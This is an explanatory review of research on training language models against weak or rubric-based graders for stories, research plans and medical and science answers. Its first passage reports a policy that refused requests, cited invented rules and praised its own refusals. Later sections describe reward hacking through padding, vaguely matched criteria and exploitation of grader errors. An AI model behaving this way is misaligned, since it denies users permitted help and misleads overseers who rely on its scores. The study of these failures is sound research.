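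Agreement on a fixed set of answers predicted these results poorly. The 14B grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but failed, while the 4B grader had the lowest and succeeded. The rubrics also differed from those in the story experiments, because gpt-oss-120b wrote one for each request without seeing any graded answers or the weak grader's mistakes.

However, the rising scores did not mean better answers. Liu and colleagues found that one of the highest-scoring policies refused requests, cited invented rules that forbade them, and praised its own refusals. The stand-in expert gave these outputs high scores. A grader that closely imitates an expert can evidently train a policy to exploit the expert's blind spots, and the performance gap recovered won't show this if the same expert measures it. Ye and Benton report no such behaviour in their stories or plans.

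### Restarting the policy with a later grader

In the main runs, the policy kept its weights whenever the grader changed. A later round could therefore go well because the grader was better or because the policy had already been trained in earlier rounds. To separate these effects, Ye and Benton saved the story grader from each round of full-trace distillation and used each saved grader to train a new policy from the beginning.

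The new policy recovered the full gap when trained with the grader from the second or third round, but not with the grader from the first, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from early in training, but the later two agreed with the expert more than the first did on stories from after several hundred steps.

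The later graders had also learned from more gradings in total, but this alone probably doesn't explain their success, because more data of the same kind should have improved their agreement on early stories too. It seems more important that their training data included stories by a policy that had already trained against a grader, with whatever faults that policy had developed.

A team can therefore also deal with over-optimization by keeping the improved grader and restarting the policy's training, instead of trying to repair the over-optimized policy. The first training run is still necessary because the grader needs to learn from stories that only a partly trained policy writes. A later grader might also work for a different policy, but the experiment didn't test this.

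### Written rationales that made story graders worse

Written reasoning had the opposite effect when Fein and colleagues trained story graders for LitBench. They used 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. A grader that gave each story only a score picked the better story in 78 per cent of the test pairs, and one that only named the better story did about as well. When the grader learned to write a rationale first, from examples by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent.

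The most important difference is probably where the reasoning came from. Opus wrote a critique of each story and then based its score on that critique, so the critique helps to predict the score. Reddit readers vote without explaining themselves, so GPT-4.1 could only guess at their reasons. Without special training, GPT-4.1 agreed with the readers 70 per cent of the time. Learning from its rationales may have lowered the grader's agreement with readers towards that level.

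The two experiments also measured different things. Fein and colleagues tested their graders on a fixed set of stories and never trained a policy against the graders. Ye and Benton's score-only grader also agreed well with the expert after each update, and its weakness appeared only as the policy trained. A bare score could therefore be better for ranking existing stories but worse as a reward.

The size of the grader doesn't explain the conflict, because the graders in the main comparison had 7 to 12 billion parameters, about the same as Qwen3-8B. Larger graders did do better when they gave rationales, reaching 74 per cent, but size made little difference to those that only named the better story.

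Other tests on fixed sets of texts give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps a grader. In *RMGAP* (2026), a score-only grader chose the preferred text in 67.7 per cent of writing pairs, while a grader that generates its verdict as text did so in 62.4 per cent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested three graders that reason first on creative writing. In English, they reached 81.8, 62.5 and 56.8 per cent, and the best score-only grader reached 62.6. The paper reports the 81.8 per cent as the result for graders that reason first, and compares it with an average of 52.7 per cent for score-only graders. Two of the four score-only graders have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

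A grader that is accurate on human stories may be less accurate on the stories a policy writes. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to compare the story the score-only grader scored highest with the one it scored lowest. People preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4 per cent of the time. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that existing reward models often score stories by language models above stories by people, a bias that would be hard to notice in a policy's own output.

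### Whether separate criteria miss how a story works

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, object to rubrics in principle, because adding up points for separate qualities ignores how those qualities depend on one another in a story. Suppose an expert gives these scores to four versions of the night-ferry story:

| | A deckhand narrates | A vain preacher narrates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 80 | 40 |
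| Ornate prose | 40 | 80 |

A rubric that awards some points for the prose and some for the narrator can't reproduce this pattern, whatever the weights. Plain and ornate prose both average 60, and so do the two narrators. The best fit therefore gives every version 60, and the policy can't learn anything from identical scores.

The example is also easy to handle, because a single criterion for whether the prose suits the narrator would separate the good versions from the bad. The objection therefore applies only to rubrics that ignore such combinations. Zou and Xu would answer that no list fixed in advance can cover everything that might make a story good. They had tried a detailed scheme themselves, with six main headings divided into smaller ones, but it failed because annotators who felt that a paragraph didn't work as a whole could not assign the fault to any one heading.

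They replaced it with interviews, in which a questioner presses a fiction expert to spell out the steps behind each judgement. An hour yields 10 to 20 usable explanations, so their set of about 100 would take five to ten hours. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these explanations and tested it on 20 story decisions, each with a good and a bad option. They used the model's probabilities to calculate how much more strongly the context favoured the good option. The average margin rose from 14.4 to 23.9 after fine-tuning (p = 0.041), while 20 factual pairs showed no significant change.

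This evidence is weak. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven stages of training and chose which stage to report by its p-value and effect size on the same 20 pairs. Only one other stage had a p-value below 0.05. Fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the model gave to the real continuations of published stories, slightly more than it lowered those for factual texts. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's probabilities. They did not train a model on rubric scores for comparison, ask people to judge any generated writing, or train a policy. The result suggests that 100 explanations can shift a small model's judgement of fiction, but it does not show whether a rubric would do worse.

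Ye and Benton's results fit the argument, since graders that learned to write an overall critique did far better than graders given rubrics. But those graders learned from thousands of gradings, while Opus wrote each rubric from ten. A fairer test would fine-tune one grader on Opus's gradings of whole stories and another on its gradings of the same stories under separate headings.

Criteria may also be more useful for training a grader than for giving it to use when grading. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts reusable criteria from human critiques and uses them to reward a grader's own critiques during training, including on examples where people recorded only which answer they preferred. Once trained, the grader works without the criteria. The method improved results on seven tests of reward models and in policy training.

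## Research plans graded with rubrics drawn from published papers

Ye and Benton's rubrics did not make Claude Haiku 4.5 a better grader of research plans, perhaps because they contained little information that the model lacked. A published paper can supply the grader with information it lacks by providing a solution to the research problem that the plan addresses. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues used language models to turn thousands of papers into research problems with matching rubrics. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the weak grader. No expert graded any plans during training.

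### From a paper to a goal and ten criteria

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads each paper and picks out up to three ideas it judges to be new. For each idea, it describes the problem and constraints the researchers faced before they had the idea. This description becomes the research goal that the policy receives. Llama also writes a reference solution, which summarizes what the researchers did, and 15 criteria for a good plan. Claude Sonnet 4 then checks the material, cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best of the candidates from each paper.

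The machine learning part of the ResearchPlanGen dataset has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper. A second part draws on medical papers, and a third on recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. Goel and colleagues trained a separate model on each part.

One test goal concerns the documentation that language models read when they use external tools. People wrote it for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The plan has to describe an automated system that keeps improving the documentation by learning from the models' attempts to use the tools. Five of the ten criteria largely repeat these requirements, such as the need to avoid manual work. The other five mostly cover points the goal leaves open. The models should learn by trial and error and explore a wide range of uses, and the revisions should stop once successive versions of the documentation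 are similar enough.

### Why an equally able grader can help

The policy sees only the goal, while the grader also sees the criteria and the reference solution, which researchers call *privileged information*. A model that would not think of trial and error when writing a plan can still tell whether someone else's plan includes it if the criteria mention it.

Suppose the policy writes eight plans for the documentation goal. In two of them, a model experiments with the tools, while the other six only analyse logs of past use. Without the criteria, the grader might score all eight equally. With them, the two plans with experiments meet one more criterion than the others. If the scores are otherwise equal, GRPO gives those two plans an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so a single criterion is enough to shift the training step towards them.

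This training only works if the policy sometimes produces the right feature by itself. If 5 per cent of its plans include trial and error, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one such plan. If 1 per cent do, only 8 per cent of groups will. Groups without such a plan provide no signal for that criterion. Goel and colleagues therefore suggest that their training brings out planning abilities the model already has.

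The policy also has little chance to memorize the criteria for particular goals, because the main model's 100 training steps, at a batch size of 64, amount to less than one pass through the machine learning goals. It has to learn habits that are useful for goals it hasn't seen, such as adding controls or spelling out how a step works. The medical model's results support this. Its scores rose by about 15 per cent on machine learning goals and 17.5 per cent on the preprints, where it did better than the model trained on preprints.

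### A criterion counts only if nothing is wrong

The grader begins by listing the plan's weaknesses, because Goel and colleagues found that models of this size are otherwise too lenient. It then takes each criterion in turn and checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

1. It covers everything the criterion asks for.
2. It explains specifically how to do it.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
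4. It gives good reasons for its choices.
5. It is no more costly or complex than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The grader lists the guidelines that this part of the plan breaks, and the criterion counts only if the list is empty. With $V_j$ for the list under criterion $j$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}[V_j = \varnothing] \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{format violation}]$$

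where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

For the documentation goal, the untrained policy proposed logging every use of a tool, looking for mismatches with the documentation and having a language model draft corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 graded this plan by the same rule and judged four criteria met, all from the half of the rubric that repeats the goal. It judged the trial-and-error criterion unmet because the plan relies on observation and includes no experiments. It also judged the criterion on handling many tools unmet, because the plan proposes a distributed pipeline for this but gives few details and doesn't account for the overhead of constant monitoring. The plan would have earned that point under a rule that required only a mention of the subject.

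The rule is so demanding that a plan with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each guideline, independently of the others, would meet a criterion only 48 per cent of the time. It also rewards a careful write-up as much as a good idea. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reference solutions met only 24 per cent of the criteria, even though they summarize the papers that the criteria came from. Llama wrote these summaries and left out many of the details and reasons.

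### The length limit

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each criterion, and language models tend to favour long answers when they grade. Goel and colleagues therefore let the policy reason before answering but capped the finished plan at 750 words. A plan that exceeds the limit, or isn't marked off from the reasoning, loses a full point, so even if it meets all ten criteria it scores 0, the same as a plan that follows both rules but meets no criteria.

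The untrained policy kept to the format more than 99 per cent of the time, so the penalty mainly keeps it from learning to break the format during training. But a plan can still meet more criteria within the word limit by naming more datasets, checks and safeguards in fewer words each, which may make it harder to carry out.

### What the human experts preferred

At the end of the project, 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans by the trained and untrained policies for 100 test goals. Three experts judged each pair, at 45 minutes per judgement, for a total of 225 hours. An annotator in the pilot had used a language model to do the work, so the researchers hid white-text instructions in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted them into a chatbot.

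The experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70 per cent of judgements, plus or minus about 5 points, though the paper's abstract gives this as 70 per cent of goals. Average scores rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where an 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

| Question to the experts | Trained plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
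| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training therefore made the plans more complete but also more complicated. The experts still preferred them overall, though they were rating how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student, who might well struggle with the added complexity.

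When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained plan 31 times and the untrained one twice. Three people who each independently chose the trained plan 70 per cent of the time would agree on it about 34 times in 100, and on the other plan about three times. The experts' split is therefore not much more decisive than the 70 per cent figure, and it is no evidence that they agreed about which goals the training had helped with.

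The experts then read the criteria and rated 84 per cent of them as at least necessary for a good plan. They judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8 per cent of the criteria and the untrained model's plans 73.8 per cent. The experts tended to count a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, although they were told to be strict.

### Gains according to stronger models

Goel and colleagues had no human grades for the medical papers and preprints, so they relied on three *reference judges*: GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These are stronger models used to check the results but not to train the policy. On average, they found relative improvements of 12 to 22 per cent. The paper's discussion of the results gives 10 to 15 per cent, but the full scores fit the higher range.

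Relative gains depend heavily on how strict the judges are. On machine learning goals, the share of satisfied criteria rose by about six points, from 25.6 to 31.4 per cent, a relative gain of 23 per cent. The share that experts counted as satisfied also rose by six points, but it started much higher, so the relative gain was only 8 per cent.

Goel and colleagues also asked the judges to compare whole plans, using the same questions they had put to the experts. The judges' majority verdict matched the experts' 69 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement 1. GPT-5 Thinking did best, at 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 did little better than chance, at 0.08. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the experts often disagreed among themselves.

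The judges were far stricter than the experts on individual criteria. Each judge rejected 89 to 98 per cent of the criteria that the experts rejected, but accepted only 22 to 49 per cent of those that the experts accepted.

Training could raise a judge's rubric scores without making that judge prefer the trained policy's plans overall. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded plans for medical goals, training on medical papers raised the share of satisfied criteria from 38.8 to 43.5 per cent. Yet when it compared whole plans, it chose the trained policy's plan only 28.5 per cent of the time. The other two judges chose the trained policy's plan in 61 and 69 per cent of comparisons. The evidence for the medical gains is therefore weaker than the evidence for the gains in machine learning, where human experts confirmed that the plans had improved.

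### What the rubric, guidelines and grader contributed

To test the parts separately, Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade its plans.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| 4B grader, with KL penalty | 21.7% |
| 4B grader, with KL penalty, no reference solution | 20.0% |
| 30B grader, with KL penalty | 23.3% |
| 30B grader, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
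| 30B grader, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| 30B grader, goal-specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| 30B grader, no quality filter on the data | 28.8% |

The 4B grader provides the clearest evidence that a grader can help a policy of its own size. Training with it raised the score by almost ten points. The much larger grader added less than two more, with up to 200 training steps instead of 100. Removing the KL penalty made more difference than the size of the grader.

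Training with the general guidelines alone, without goal-specific criteria, produced half of the full gain, 8.9 of 17.7 points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from demanding specific, well-reasoned plans, and the criteria from the papers account for the rest. The final score uses both the guidelines and the criteria, which favours a policy trained on both. In separate comparisons of whole plans, model judges still preferred the full method to guidelines alone 63 per cent of the time and to criteria alone 69 per cent of the time, but they rated its plans less feasible than those from either simpler method.

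Nobody tested the 4B grader without the criteria. That test would have shown directly how much hidden information helps a grader that is no more capable than the policy.

Training Qwen3-4B to copy the reference solutions lowered its score from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent. The model learned their style, down to the same first word, but began to miss requirements stated outright in the goal.

### Over-optimization after about 120 steps

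The main policy over-optimized. The Qwen grader's scores rose throughout training, but Claude Sonnet 4's stopped rising with them at about step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which apparently raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100.

The grader records every broken guideline, which helps to locate the problem. On specific detail, Claude Sonnet 4's scores improved until about step 140, then diverged from the Qwen grader's. On cost and effort, the Qwen grader judged that the plans were becoming more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they were becoming less so. The human experts' low ratings for feasibility suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was right. More criteria from papers would probably not fix this, because each criterion rewards a plan for including something. Only the efficiency guideline discourages adding more,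 and the weak grader applied it badly.

Goel and colleagues needed a stronger model to judge when to stop training. They acknowledge that a team training the most capable model available would have no stronger judge and would need human experts for these checks.

### One published solution as the standard

The experts' 84 per cent approval shows that most of the criteria belong in the rubric, but not that the rubric is complete. The experts rated the ten items they were given and did not list what was missing, so a rubric could have earned full approval while omitting the most likely reason for an experiment to fail.

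A rubric drawn from a paper is likely to have gaps, because the authors describe the choices they made and may never mention problems that their approach happened to avoid. For example, a system that rewrites tool documentation could tailor it so closely to one model that human developers can no longer use it. If the authors never considered this problem, the rubric will have no criterion for it.

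The criteria can also be too narrow. One in the documentation example requires the plan to decide when to stop revising by how similar consecutive versions are. A plan could instead stop when revisions no longer improve models' success rate on a set of test tasks. This may be the better rule, since two versions can be alike and equally bad, but a grader that applied the criterion literally would reject it. Goel and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by telling Llama to leave out minor details, because other solutions may be valid, and by telling the grader that the reference solution is only one possible approach. The experiments did not test whether a small grader follows that advice on plans that experts judged good but that differed from the paper.

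Even the goal depends on the published solution, because Llama writes it to lead to a particular idea. The task therefore doesn't include choosing what to investigate. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this help. Its policy receives summaries of earlier papers and must find both an unsolved problem and a method. The hidden criteria still come from the later paper that built on this work, and again count only if the plan breaks no general guideline. Chen and colleagues asked the later papers' authors whether the chosen earlier papers had shaped their idea, and 16 of the 20 who replied were satisfied. This supports the choice of papers, but a plan that took a sensible direction different from the later paper's could still miss most of the criteria.

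### PaperGym: keeping the answer out of the question

The documentation example also has the opposite weakness, since a policy can meet half of the criteria by elaborating on what the goal already says. To measure how common this is, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether each criterion could be inferred from the question alone. In ResearchPlanGen, the model judged that 31 per cent of the machine learning criteria and 34 per cent of those from preprints could be.

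To reduce this leakage, Wang and colleagues split each paper into parts. One model writes the question from only the research goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then drafts one set of criteria from the question and another from both the question and the answer, merges them and keeps the ten most important. Leakage falls to 3.7 per cent according to the same model, which was assessing criteria it had written, and no human checked the result.

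Lower leakage has a drawback, because the less the question reveals, the more a good score depends on guessing what the authors did. GPT-5.1 satisfied 62 per cent of the criteria on the machine learning goals of ResearchPlanGen, but only 37 per cent on PaperGym's test of new methods. The difference may arise partly because PaperGym's problems are harder and partly because sound plans lose marks when they differ from the published one. A criterion that repeats a constraint stated in the question still has some value, because it penalises plans that ignore the constraint.

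One of PaperGym's experiments casts doubt on how much the published answer adds. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with different sets of criteria. Criteria drafted from the question alone led to a score of 13.2 on new methods, compared with 12.3 for those drafted with the answer and 14.2 for the two sets merged. The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Still, a more capable model's general knowledge of good research may help a small model as much as the details of what one team did.

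PaperGym also uses each rubric twice. In the first stage, the policy writes a plan without seeing the rubric, while a copy of the same model reads the rubric and the unfinished plan and predicts each next token. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the copy's, which gives the policy guidance at every token instead of one score per plan. The second stage uses GRPO, with 70 per cent of the reward from the specific criteria and 30 per cent from the seven guidelines. The grader now scores the guidelines separately, so a plan can lose points for vagueness and still get credit for the criterion concerned.

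| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.7 |
| Copying reference answers | 32.8 |
| First stage only | 35.8 |
| GRPO only | 35.9 |
| Both stages | 38.6 |

The 4B and 8B models graded their own plans during GRPO. The 1.7B model was too unreliable to grade itself, even with the criteria and a reference answer in its prompt, so the 4B model graded its plans instead. Criteria and reference answers evidently help only a grader that is already able to apply them.

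Three model judges, and no human experts, compared the resulting plans with those of the untrained 1.7B model. The trained model won 73.6 per cent of comparisons overall after the first stage, but only 68.2 per cent after both. The second stage raised its win rate for novel insight from 63 to 80 per cent but lowered its win rate for scientific soundness from 72 to 62 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the dominance of criteria about new methods and partly to reward hacking, in which the model, with no penalty for length, wrote longer plans to match more criteria.

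## Medical and science answers: how training exploits the weak grader and the rubric

A policy can earn more points by writing longer answers if the grader credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or if the answers meet the criteria but the rubric deducts nothing for padding or mistakes. A more accurate grader would remove the false credits but wouldn't fix the gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure the two problems separately. They have stronger models grade a policy's answers with the same rubric to find the grader's errors, and then compare answers without the rubric to find what it leaves out.

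### Four training runs and three reference judges

In the main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small model from Alibaba), to answer open-ended questions in medicine or science. Each question has its own list of weighted yes/no criteria, as in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Each subject had two runs, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues had used as their stand-in expert. All four runs used the same training settings.

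The reference judges are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They receive the same questions, answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the training grader, so any difference in scores comes from the graders. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible graders with the judges' majority vote, using the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject.

| Grader | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly accepted |
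|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Much of GPT-4o-mini's 82.9 per cent agreement with the judges can come from criteria that the answers plainly fail. If the judges accepted 30 of 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini, at its measured error rates, would miss about seven of those and accept about ten others. Around three in ten of the points it awards would then be undeserved, and the policy learns from those points.

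Qwen3-30B-A3B accepts far too much with these instructions. Goel and colleagues used the same model to grade research plans, but their instructions made it list weaknesses first, which these don't.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues grade the policy's answers to 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader counts it as met now but did not at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

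$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. The sums run over the criteria for all the test questions. An invented question about recovering from a stomach bug shows how the counting works.

| Criterion | Weight | Weak grader, step 100 | Weak grader, step 125 | Judges who accept it at step 125 |
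|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends small, frequent sips and explains why | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three signs of severe dehydration | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to seek medical help | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Explains how rehydration salts work | 5 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the judges unanimously reject one with a weight of 5, so the rate is 50 per cent. The last criterion is left out because the weak grader had already credited it at step 100. The third isn't counted as a false credit because one judge accepts it, so the measure probably understates the true share of false credits.

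### A weak grader's false credits

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the science run with GPT-4o-mini, three quarters of the newly credited weight was for things no reference judge could find in the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judges rated the larger policies' answers as better, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

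The policies improved under the weak grader. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and ended at 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing. The exploitation rate can rise either because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. For example, if one check has 60 sound new credits and 40 false ones, and a later check has 20 sound and 40 false, the rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Since the judges' scores levelled off, a shortage of real improvements probably explains part of the rise in the observed exploitation rate. A criterion that the policy loses and then regains also counts as new each time.

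A separate test confirms that training with the weak grader eventually made the policy worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. It lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text gives a quarter. The policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Stopping the weak grader's training run at its best point would have kept about three quarters of the improvement achieved with the strong grader.

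*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the weak grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, checked the answers. On the harder part of HealthBench, Claude's scores peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72 per cent. In science, Claude's scores dropped from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's errors almost all favoured the policy. The criteria that it rejected but Claude accepted never exceeded 3.1 per cent of the total. Both teams include researchers from Scale AI, so this is not a fully independent replication.

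A grader may not need to be large to be good. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with it. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares three training graders, and a 32-billion-parameter model produced policies about as good as those from a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial one. The paper's explanation is that reliability in applying a given rubric matters more than general ability. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the choice of grader still affects the policy when the rubric stays the same, as one would expect if the graders differ in reliability.

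The rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret than those for GPT-4o-mini, because the reference judges make mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on answers by older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the judges did, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The judges rejected 15 to 28 per cent of new credits under GPT-OSS-120B, but some of those credits may therefore have been correct.

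### Three ways to earn a point without meeting the criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits across the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. One medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. This table shows invented answers that could each earn the point through a different error.

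| Error | Share of cases | What the answer says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. | The dilution of the blood |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | A slightly lower haemoglobin level is normal in pregnancy and doesn't mean that red cells are being lost. | The whole explanation, which a knowledgeable grader can supply for itself |
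| Loose topical match | 29.4% | The body makes more blood during pregnancy and needs more iron. | The comparison between plasma and red cells, and the dilution |

A policy can produce such answers without knowing the physiology in detail. If several answers to a question mention blood volume and only one explains the dilution, a lenient grader gives them all the point, so the better answer gains no advantage from that criterion.

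The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion in each category was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general difficulties in applying rubrics, not the weaknesses of a particular model. But the categories are broad and a language model sorted the errors, so the analysis could have missed finer differences.

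Clearer instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already told every grader to mark a criterion with several parts as unmet unless the answer met all of them. Even so, accepting an answer that missed a part was the most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini often failed to apply the instruction, much as Qwen3-8B did with the expert's prompt in the story experiments.

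### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

To find out what the rubrics omit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. When judging without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

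| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics mainly reward completeness. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carry 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carry 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

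For example, an answer can include a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, and still give poor advice. After training, the policy satisfied 60.4 per cent of the criteria for such disclaimers, up from 25.6 per cent, but the safety rating fell slightly.

The policy's individual claims may have stayed about as reliable even though factual correctness dropped. As answers to a question met more inclusion criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The judges score answers by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer with one false claim in ten therefore scores higher than one with three in thirty, although the error rate is the same. A patient may still be worse off with the longer answer, because it contains more false statements to act on.

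The judges without the rubric also had preferences built into their instructions. The prompt asked them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No human compared the answers. The trained policy was clearly better by the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, scoring 0.32 to the original's 0.21. Judges without a rubric preferred the original's answers to HealthBench questions in only 57 per cent of the cases with a clear result. The evidence that the rubrics neglect concision is therefore strong, but how much worse the answers became depends on how much a reader minds the length.

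Grader errors made the decline steeper. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively with the same graders. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) somewhat supports the explanation based on rubric omissions, because rewarding precision produced answers that scored 2.64 points higher on conciseness and 0.76 points higher on factual correctness than those produced by rewarding rubric coverage.

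### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking for over-optimization with three leading models is expensive, and a team may have no stronger model to ask. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a signal that requires no grader, the *self-internalization gap*. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

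$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is its rubric, $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The gap is normally negative because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric. At −0.4, each token is on average about 0.67 times as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

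This works because the policy writes far better answers when it sees the rubric. With the rubric, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the reference judges even before training, but without it the policy never scored above 0.38 during training. As long as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria, the answers it writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it, and the gap narrows. Once the policy mainly learns to exploit the grader, the gap stops narrowing.

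In all four runs, the gap followed the reference judges' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It also came closest to zero within 100 steps of the judges' highest score. This match in timing is more useful than the correlations, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. The training graders' scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

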